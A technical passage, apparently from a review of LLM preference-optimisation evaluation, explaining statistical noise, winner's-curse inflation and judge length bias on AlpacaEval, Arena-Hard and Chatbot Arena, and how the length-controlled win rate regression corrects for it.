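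AlpacaEval's judge outputs probabilities, which vary less than zeros and ones, so the actual standard error is a little smaller than the win-or-lose formula gives. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports standard errors for about ten methods. For DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has a raw win rate of 42.7%, the standard error is 1.48 points, compared with 1.74 from the formula. In the same table, DPO and three of its variants have LC win rates between 46.8% and 48.2%. All four are within about one standard error of each other, so their order is almost no evidence of which is better.

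Arena-Hard's intervals are probably too narrow. The bootstrap redraws single judgments as if all 1,000 were independent, but the two judgments on each prompt usually agree, so they carry less information than judgments on two different prompts. For DPO's Arena-Hard score of 32.7%, 1,000 independent win-or-lose judgments would give an interval of ±2.9 points, and 500 would give ±4.1. Sun and colleagues report −2.6 to +2.7, which is closer to the first, but ties also narrow the interval, so the comparison is only suggestive. Redrawing whole prompts, with both judgments attached, would fix the problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error.

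### Comparing two models on the same prompts

If two models answered different prompts, the standard error of the gap between them would be $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$. With 1.5 points for each model, that is 2.1, and only a gap above 4.2 points would pass the usual 5% test. But candidates in a comparison answer the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A paired test uses this by computing the difference in scores on each prompt and taking the standard error of those differences:

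$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts.

Suppose model A beats the baseline on 200 of the 805 prompts and model B on 180, a gap of 2.5 points. Prompts that both win or both lose don't affect the gap. If A alone wins 120 prompts and B alone wins 100, the standard error is 1.8 points and the gap could easily be chance. If A alone wins 60 and B alone wins 40, the gap is the same but the standard error is 1.2 points, and the result is just significant. Readers need the scores on each prompt to tell these cases apart, because the two win rates in a published table are the same in both.

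Without those scores, a rule of thumb can be used to estimate the standard error of a gap. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a gap is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. If both models' scores have the same standard error, this corresponds to $\rho = 0.5$. Most of those evaluations mark answers right or wrong without an LLM judge, so the rule may not carry over exactly. Candidates trained from one SFT checkpoint may also be more alike than Wang's pairs. If the rule holds for AlpacaEval, a gap must be at least about 2.9 points to pass the 5% test.

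Chance also affects whether a real difference passes the test. By Miller's formula, a real difference must be at least $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors, or 4.2 points on AlpacaEval, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a two-point difference as reliably would take about 3,500 prompts.

Two models' win rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so overlap alone, which readers often check, doesn't show that two methods are equal. If both win rates have the same standard error, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, even without pairing, but the two 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9.

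### What the published intervals cover

| Source of noise | What varies | Covered by the interval? | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which prompts the benchmark contains | Yes | More prompts |
| Decoding | Which answer the model happens to give | Yes | Several answers per prompt |
| Judge | The verdict on the same two answers | Random variation only | Repeated verdicts, in both orders |
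| Training seed | Which model the training run produces | No | Several training runs |

The usual confidence interval is calculated from the spread of scores across prompts. Each prompt gets its own sampled answer and its own verdict, so random variation in either adds to that spread. But a training run that turns out slightly better than average can raise the scores on all prompts together, which leaves the spread unchanged, so the interval doesn't account for it. The interval also misses a judge's steady preference for one model's style, for the same reason.

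Noise from decoding deserves more attention than it gets. Wang found that, once models are compared in pairs, the noise from sampled answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In one example, which resembles a comparison of training methods, two models trained from the same checkpoint were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish them, but pairing gave a gap of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each question's score over five successive training checkpoints raised that to 3.5. Averaging several answers from one finished model reduces noise in the same way. Miller calculates that, for questions with evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. On AlpacaEval, judging four answers per question would cost about $40, usually much less than another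 training run.

Meng and colleagues always took the most probable token on Arena-Hard, which removes decoding noise but can increase the variance between questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce decoding noise. On a true-or-false test where a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging many sampled answers to each question would leave a variance of 1/12 per question. At temperature zero, the model would always be right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest, giving a variance of 1/4 that averaging repeated answers can't reduce.

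The size of the training-seed noise is mostly unknown because published comparisons rarely repeat the training. If a new seed typically moved a model's win rate by one point, for example, the standard error of a gap between two single runs would rise from 1.5 to 2.1 points, and the significance threshold from 2.9 to 4.0. Three runs per method would lower the threshold to about 3.3.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to AlpacaEval, a standard error reported as 1.2 points should be between 2 and 3 points.

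### Why the best of many candidates looks better than it is

So far, the two models being compared were chosen in advance. A team that picks the highest of $K$ scores also selects for luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decisions in general. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

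Suppose all $K$ candidates are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s$. The table gives the expected error of the highest score, first in multiples of $s$ and then in points for $s = 1.5$.

| $K$ | Expected inflation | Upper bound | Points, independent errors | Points, $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85$s$ | 1.48$s$ | 1.3 | 0.9 |
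| 8 | 1.42$s$ | 2.04$s$ | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.87$s$ | 2.45$s$ | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.51$s$ | 3.03$s$ | 3.8 | 2.7 |

The upper bound is $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$, and the proof is short. Let $M$ be the largest of the errors $e_1, \dots, e_K$. For any positive $t$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tM}\big] \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t e_k}\big] = K e^{t^2 s^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of $K$ positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[M] \le \frac{\ln K}{t} + \frac{t s^2}{2}$, which is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln K}/s$. The bound grows slowly with $K$. Most of the inflation comes from the first few candidates, and going from 8 candidates to 100 raises the expected inflation by only about three quarters.

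The proof does not require independent errors, but correlation makes the actual inflation smaller. When all candidates answer the same prompts, their errors are partly shared. For example, an easy set of prompts raises every score without changing the winner. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the inflation from selection is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is 0.71 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.32 at $\rho = 0.9$.

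Real differences in quality between candidates also help. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the spacing equals one standard deviation of the noise, the best option is chosen 73% of the time, and the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average. If the spacing is two standard deviations, the best option is chosen 92% of the time and the average shortfall drops to 0.21. On AlpacaEval, the noise specific to one candidate is about one point when $s = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, so if three methods were truly one point apart, a team would pick the best about seven times in ten.

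### Shrinking the winner's score

The inflation can be corrected by pulling each score towards the average of the candidates. Suppose that the candidates' true qualities are normally distributed around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, and that the noise specific to each candidate has variance $s^2$. A candidate that scores $y$ then has an expected true quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid y] = \mu + B\,(y - \mu), \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

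The variance $V$ of the observed scores is about $\tau^2 + s^2$, so a team can estimate $B$ as $1 - s^2/V$, or as zero if that value is negative. The winner's expected true advantage over the runner-up is $B$ times the observed gap.

If a winner leads by three points, with $s = 1$, and the candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 2, then $B = 0.75$ and the expected advantage is 2.3 points. If the standard deviation is only 1.2, most of the spread is noise, so $B$ is 0.31 and the expected advantage is 0.9 points. With a handful of candidates, $V$ is a rough estimate, and the correction will pull down too much a method that really is far better than the rest.

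### LSC-DPO's eight targets

The sweep by Qu and colleagues over eight values of $z^*$, LSC-DPO's target for $\beta m$, has the numbers needed to try this out. They put the standard errors at 1.0 to 1.2 points. These are the LC win rates:

| $z^*$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 4.3 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 21.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
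| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 21.1 | 22.1 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 13.7 |

On Llama3-8B, LSC-DPO leads SimPO by 3.0 points when it uses the best-scoring of the eight targets. If all eight targets were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be too high by about $1.42 \times 1.1 = 1.6$ points on average. Choosing the best score would then explain about half of the lead over SimPO.

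The targets are clearly not equally good, since 0.20 and 0.30 score far too low to win by luck. The other six average 20.9, with a variance of 1.15. If their errors of 1.1 points are independent, the errors alone would produce a variance of 1.21, so $B$ is zero and the best estimate for all six is 20.9. With $\rho = 0.5$, the specific noise has a variance of 0.6, $B$ is 0.47, and the estimate for $z^* = 0.40$ is 21.7. LSC-DPO's lead over SimPO shrinks from 3.0 points to between 1.2 and 2.0, so chance in the selection accounts for between a third and three fifths of the original lead. The steady decline from 0.40 to 0.70 suggests that the specific noise is small, which favours the higher estimate.

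What remains is still subject to sampling error. The rule of thumb gives a standard error of 1.1 points for the gap between two methods here, so the confidence interval is about ±2.2 points. Judging by this model alone, LSC-DPO's true lead over SimPO could be zero.

Qu and colleagues anticipated the objection by first narrowing the target to between 0.35 and 0.45 on separate data. This partly answers it by reducing the number of candidates from eight to three and the expected overshoot to at most 0.9 points. Averaging over the three targets in the range avoids the remaining selection and gives 21.6 on Llama3-8B and 19.9 on Qwen3-8B, which puts LSC-DPO 2.4 and 2.7 points above DPO. Luck in choosing the target is unlikely to explain an improvement on both models, although neither figure accounts for variation between training seeds. LSC-DPO leads the strongest rival by 1.9 and 0.5 points. These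 leads slightly understate its advantage, since the best of ten rivals has probably been lucky too, but they don't establish that it is the best method.

They also ran the chosen models on MT-Bench without further tuning, so those scores are free of this selection, but MT-Bench barely separates the methods. On Llama3-8B, three of the eleven methods share the top score, three more are within 0.1 of it, and another two are within 0.3. On Qwen3-8B, LSC-DPO leads with 7.8, and four methods tie for second at 7.6. The scores are rounded to one decimal, so a reported gap of 0.1 could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 0.2. With only 80 questions, a gap of 0.1 reaches two standard errors only if the difference between two models' average grades on a question has a standard deviation below 0.45. Differences that consistent would be surprising for whole-number grades from 1 to 10.

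Some published gaps are much larger than this kind of noise. Sun and colleagues report that their method raises SimPO's LC win rate on Mistral-7B-Instruct by 6.5 points, with standard errors of about 1.3 for each model. That gap is 3.5 standard errors even in an unpaired test. The choice of prompts almost certainly doesn't explain it, though judge bias or unequal tuning still could.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

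Selecting the best of many scores has also caused a public dispute about Chatbot Arena, the site the three benchmarks use to support their claim that they track human opinion. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let companies test several unreleased models at once and publish only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the site in the first three months of 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

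To show the effect directly, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing, but the paper reports it inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

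LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose variance the researchers had simply chosen. In its own analysis, it estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many models as capacity allowed. An accompanying note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with noise, and that finding the best variant is part of what a benchmark is for.

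LMArena seems right about the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants should overshoot its true rating by about 14 points, which is close to LMArena's figure. The two identical copies had wider intervals, roughly ±21 points each, so a gap of 17 is what one would expect from chance. But this doesn't refute the objection to selective publication. With intervals that wide, a developer that submits the same model twice and keeps the higher rating gains about 6 points on average, and a few points can move a model up several places in a crowded part of the ranking.

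Singh and colleagues also found that when they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from 0 to 70%, the model's Arena-Hard win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard involves no human votes, so the result is not evidence about Chatbot Arena itself. That reply makes the finding more relevant to anyone who chooses methods by Arena-Hard. The 26-point gain is far larger than chance would produce, and it came from training on prompts that resemble the test.

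LMArena's main defence is that new users keep voting after a model's release, so the luck in its rating fades. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard v0.1 use fixed prompts and have no such correction, so a model that scored well by luck keeps its inflated score until somebody tests it on new prompts.

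## Why longer answers win, and how length-controlled scoring corrects for it

Using more prompts and training runs reduces the effect of chance on scores, but it doesn't correct a judge's bias towards long answers. Length also affects the comparison of methods before judging. Labellers of preference pairs tend to pick the longer answer, and training amplifies that tendency, more with some methods than with others. The judge then gives the resulting longer answers higher scores. AlpacaEval's length-controlled (LC) win rate uses a regression to try to remove the judge's length bias from the scores.

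### Longer answers in the preference data

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that always picking the longer answer in a pair identified the preferred one 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open questions. The rate was 59.6% in a set of StackExchange answers ranked by upvotes and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of dialogues in which a model wrote deliberately better and worse replies. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found an equally mild preference for longer answers in two other datasets. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (Anthropic-HH), and 37.9 against 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries.

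This preference for longer answers is partly justified, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. But models trained on the preference pairs learn it much more strongly than the data justify. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of their datasets and had it score eight answers to each prompt. The average correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on StackExchange and 0.67 on RLCD. The WebGPT reward model matched the human labels 61.5% of the time, only six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer.

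Tracking the reward models' confidence in each training pair over several epochs suggests why. Confidence stayed low for most pairs. It rose mainly for pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one, and when the models were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher. Length seems to be an easy feature to learn, and the models learned little beyond it.

One remedy is to balance the data by dropping pairs until the preferred answer is longer as often as it is shorter. This worked very well on StackExchange, where the correlation between reward and length fell to −0.09. The final language model wrote answers of 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons against the model trained on the unbalanced data. On WebGPT, however, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 despite balancing.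 A team therefore can't assume that balancing the data will remove length bias.

### How training amplifies the tilt

Singhal and colleagues then used the reward models to train Llama-7B with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on StackExchange, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

Training raised the reward as well as the length of the answers. To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length alone, *A Long Way to Go* sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket. Answers in the same bucket differ by fewer than 20 tokens, so length can explain little of the gain within a bucket. These within-bucket gains made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on StackExchange, where the answers were already close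 to the length limit and had little room to grow.

They also removed the reward model altogether and rewarded nothing but length. For an answer of $\ell$ tokens and a target of $L$ tokens, the reward was $1 - |\ell/L - 1|$. A panel of 12 simulated raters, built on OpenAI's models, compared the results with the SFT checkpoint's answers. The average length in tokens is in brackets:

| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
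|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward contains no information about quality, yet it did as well as one learned from thousands of preferences. Picking the longest of eight answers (bottom row) gave longer text than the length reward did on WebGPT and RLCD but won only about half the time, which suggests that the raters weren't just counting words. Singhal and colleagues suspect that PPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT checkpoint matters here. The penalty discourages repetition and padding, so the model has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. When they removed it, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, even though the answers became longer. Length-only training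 can therefore improve answers a little, but a win rate can't show whether a method learned what people value or learned to write more.

DPO can also make answers longer, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic-HH and on the Reddit summaries, and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. The answers were about twice as long on average as those in the training data. Lower values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from the SFT checkpoint, gave longer answers.

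DPO's implicit reward for an answer is $\beta s_\theta(y)$, the scaled change in its log-probability. Park and colleagues found little or no relation between this reward and length on the answers in the preference data, but length explained 30 to 46% of the reward's variance on answers the trained models wrote. A check on the preference data would therefore miss the problem, which appears only when the model writes answers unlike those it trained on.

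Answers also grow longer early in training. In one run on Anthropic-HH, they nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, peaked at the same point, and further training made answers longer without raising it. Park and colleagues think this explains why DPO often seems to converge within a few hundred steps.

The loss is part of the cause, because $s_\theta(y)$ is a sum over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, $s_\theta(y)$ rises by 2 for an answer of 100 tokens and by 8 for an answer of 400, so the longer answer moves the margin four times as far. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and proposes a modified likelihood that shortened answers by 10 to 40% while improving benchmark results.

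### How R-DPO and SimPO respond

Park and colleagues developed R-DPO to counter this. They subtract a penalty $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and then repeat the derivation of DPO. Solving for the original reward now gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) + \alpha |y|.$$

As before, $Z(x)$ cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, but the lengths remain. The loss for one pair, with $m$ as the margin, is

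$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

The extra term changes how much each pair counts. At the start of training, when $m = 0$, plain DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a value that Park and colleagues used on Anthropic-HH, R-DPO gives a pair a weight of $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The model learns most from pairs in which the rater chose the shorter answer, and length can't have been the reason for those choices.

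At a fixed $\beta$, the penalty shortened answers considerably without significantly changing the win rate, which rose slightly on the Anthropic-HH dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries. But a low $\beta$ with the penalty produced answers as long as those from $\beta = 0.5$ without it, and its win rates were higher by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries. These experiments used one small model and two datasets, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

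SimPO replaces the sum over tokens with an average. In the example above, both answers then gain 0.02, whatever their length. Zhao and colleagues explain that averaging divides each answer's contribution to the gradient by its length, so long answers no longer dominate the update. When they added this normalisation to DPO, answers became shorter on average at every $\beta$ they tried.

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO without length normalisation. On Mistral-Base, the LC win rate dropped from 21.5 to 11.9, and the model produced long, repetitive text. SimPO has no reference model, so the un-normalised loss compares raw log-probabilities, which are lower for longer answers because they have more tokens. If each token has a log-probability of −1, a preferred answer of 300 tokens starts with a log-probability 100 lower than a rejected answer of 200 tokens. To close that gap, training has to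 raise the probability of long text in general. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability from each answer's, so both start with the same score, which removes part of the problem.

This matches the correlations Meng and colleagues measured on held-out data between an answer's length and its average log-probability per token. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. But they caution that these figures don't predict how long a model's answers will be. DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's, or slightly shorter, despite the higher correlation.

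CPO, another variant, uses un-normalised log-probabilities and no reference model, together with an SFT term. Its answers were 50% longer than SimPO's on average. Here are four methods on Mistral-Instruct:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, LC | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 |
| R-DPO | 27.3 | 24.5 | 16.1 |
| CPO | 23.8 | 28.8 | 22.6 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 |

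CPO leads DPO by 3.9 points on raw win rate but trails it by 3.0 points on LC win rate. CPO also comes first on Arena-Hard v0.1, which has no length correction, and Meng and colleagues suggest that its long answers may be the reason. Among the eleven methods in Qu and colleagues' 2026 results on Qwen3-8B, CPO again ranks higher by raw win rate (second) than by LC win rate (seventh).

SimPO's advantage can depend on the correction too. When Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-Instruct on better preference pairs, SimPO and DPO had the same raw win rate, so SimPO's entire 5.5-point lead in LC win rate came from the correction. But in the earlier Llama-3-Instruct runs, SimPO led on both measures even though its answers averaged 1,825 characters and DPO's 1,837, so length can't explain much of that lead.

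### What the judge rewards in a long answer

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that the AlpacaEval judge does not reward length alone. GPT-4 Turbo's answers copied three times over lost to the single copy more often than they won, and answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. But when GPT-4 Turbo was asked for comprehensive answers, these beat its normal answers, which in turn beat concise ones.

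They conclude that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, measured by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the prompt). A three-sentence instruction to give a detailed, relevant and logical answer raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate on AlpacaEval from 50.0 to 70.2 and GPT-3.5's from 15.5 to 29.9. Both gains are larger than SimPO's 9.9-point raw lead over DPO in the table above, so a change of prompt can raise the raw score more than a better training method does.

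Readers often want more information, so this finding partly justifies the judge's preference, but not if the judge also rewards wrong information. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tests this for judges that assess answers about images. In the original benchmark, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the share of pairs in which the more informative answer was wrong rose to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The paper measures length bias separately, as the judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer minus its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A team can easily repeat that calculation for any judge if it has pairs with trusted labels.

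Human readers also favour longer answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, the preference for longer replies was 17.3% among LLM judges and 12.9% among people. If human opinion is the standard, only the difference between these figures is judge error.

Judges don't always prefer longer answers. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between an answer's length and the judge's score. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specially trained models but did not score higher for it. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) examined a related question, whether judges make more mistakes on long answers, using six datasets and four recent judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of the datasets,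 but the pattern did not hold across all six. Evidence of length bias from AlpacaEval therefore doesn't show how large the bias is for a newer judge or a different kind of task.

### The regression behind the LC win rate

To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues model the judge's verdicts. For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers $m$ is

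$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, on the log-odds scale.

The length term starts from $\ell_m - \ell_b$, the difference in length between the two answers to this instruction. Dividing by the standard deviation puts it on a common scale. The hyperbolic tangent ($\tanh$) is nearly linear near zero and flattens towards 1 and −1, so that the tenth extra paragraph matters less than the first. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect for this model.

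In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how strongly that difficulty affects the tested model compared with the baseline. The baseline may be much better at coding than at small talk, for instance, and accounting for such differences makes the other estimates more precise.

The form of the equation preserves two useful properties of a win rate. A model compared with itself scores exactly 50, because every term is zero. If the two models swap places, every term changes sign, so a score of 30 becomes 70. Dividing a win rate by answer length would generally break both properties.

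Dubois and colleagues fitted the regression in two stages. They first estimated all the $\gamma_x$ together from the verdicts on more than 120 models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at one. They then held these difficulties fixed and estimated the other coefficients separately for each model. Since the baseline never changes, its coefficients merge into the tested model's, which leaves three numbers to estimate from 805 verdicts. Because each model is fitted separately, adding a new one to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. The software uses cross-entropy loss, five-fold cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients to limit overfitting. The correction needs no new verdicts, so it adds nothing to the cost of the original evaluation.

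The final step sets the length term to zero and keeps the rest. This is what the equation predicts for answers of equal length, since $\tanh(0) = 0$. Averaged over the instructions, the LC win rate is

$$100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

Suppose that for one instruction the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, so the tested model is somewhat weaker than the baseline. Its length coefficient is 0.8, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1) = 0.61$, which brings the total to 0.21. The predicted chance that the judge prefers the longer answer is therefore $\sigma(0.21)$, or 55.2%. With the length term set to zero, the total is −0.4 and the predicted chance is 40.1%.

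An answer two standard deviations longer would raise the uncorrected prediction only to 59.2%, because $\tanh$ is already close to its limit. An answer one standard deviation shorter would lower it to 26.7%. The corrected value is 40.1% in both cases. Small models in method comparisons often have LC win rates above their raw ones because their answers tend to be shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, and the regression adjusts their win rates upward to correct for this.

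### How well the correction did in tests

Dubois and colleagues first checked whether a model could still raise its score by writing more. They asked several models to give as much detail as possible, and then to be as concise as possible while still including the necessary information.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
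| GPT-4 Turbo | LC | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | LC | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4-0613 | Raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4-0613 | LC | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | LC | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

Length-controlled scoring shrinks the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores across prompts from 41.4 points to 9.7, and almost eliminates the range for Mixtral. Across all the models tested, it reduces the variation between prompts, relative to the average score, from about 25% to 10%.

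Length control works less well for GPT-4-0613 and Claude 2.1. Their LC win rates still differ by about 12 points between the concise and the detailed prompt, only slightly less than the raw differences of 13.8 and 15.2. Part of this gap may reflect real quality, because a two-sentence answer can leave out something useful. But 12 points is far more than the usual gap between two preference-optimisation methods, so a method that mainly makes a model give more detail could gain several points even on the corrected score.

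The correction also brought AlpacaEval closer to human opinion. Across 38 models, it raised the win rate's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test of the improvement gave $p = 0.07$, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

As expected, length control raised models that wrote short answers and lowered those that wrote long ones. GPT-4-0613, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places. Snorkel's DPO-trained Mistral model, which averaged 2,616 characters and submitted the best of 16 attempts, lost eight places as its win rate fell from 34.9 to 30.0. Dubois and colleagues note that the models that lost the most were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's length bias, on purpose or not.

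Length correction can itself be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate of this set was 3.7. Because the short answers lost and the full-length ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9 at equal length. To counter this, they added a further penalty on the length coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$, which makes the regression explain a poor result by the model term first and use length only for the remainder. The penalty lowered the score to 12.2, still more than three times the raw win rate, and hardly changed the scores of models whose answers had not been manipulated.

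"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compares its regression with two simpler corrections that others had proposed. A length-balanced win rate averages the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length.

| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between prompts | Points gained by truncation |
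|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced score is fragile because one of its two groups may contain very few prompts. The length-normalised score is less affected by truncation than the regression-based score, but it can no longer be interpreted as a win rate.

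### Where the correction can go wrong

The length correction depends on $\phi_{m,b}$, which the regression can estimate only from differences between prompts. It measures whether a model wins more often where its answer is unusually long compared with the baseline's. That can happen even if the judge doesn't favour length, because a model may write more on subjects it answers well. The regression would then attribute the effect of better answers to length and correct too much. If the model instead writes more on subjects it answers poorly, the regression would correct too little. The truncation test deliberately exploits the first error, but ordinary training could produce a mild version of it.

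The opposite problem arises when a candidate lengthens every answer by about the same amount, because the LC win rate would then keep much of the advantage from padding. The length term barely varies between prompts, so the data can't separate it from the model term, and the extra penalty on $\phi_{m,b}$ shifts most of the credit to the model term. This follows from the equation, but Dubois and colleagues didn't test it. The problem is smaller in practice because real models' answers vary a good deal in length.

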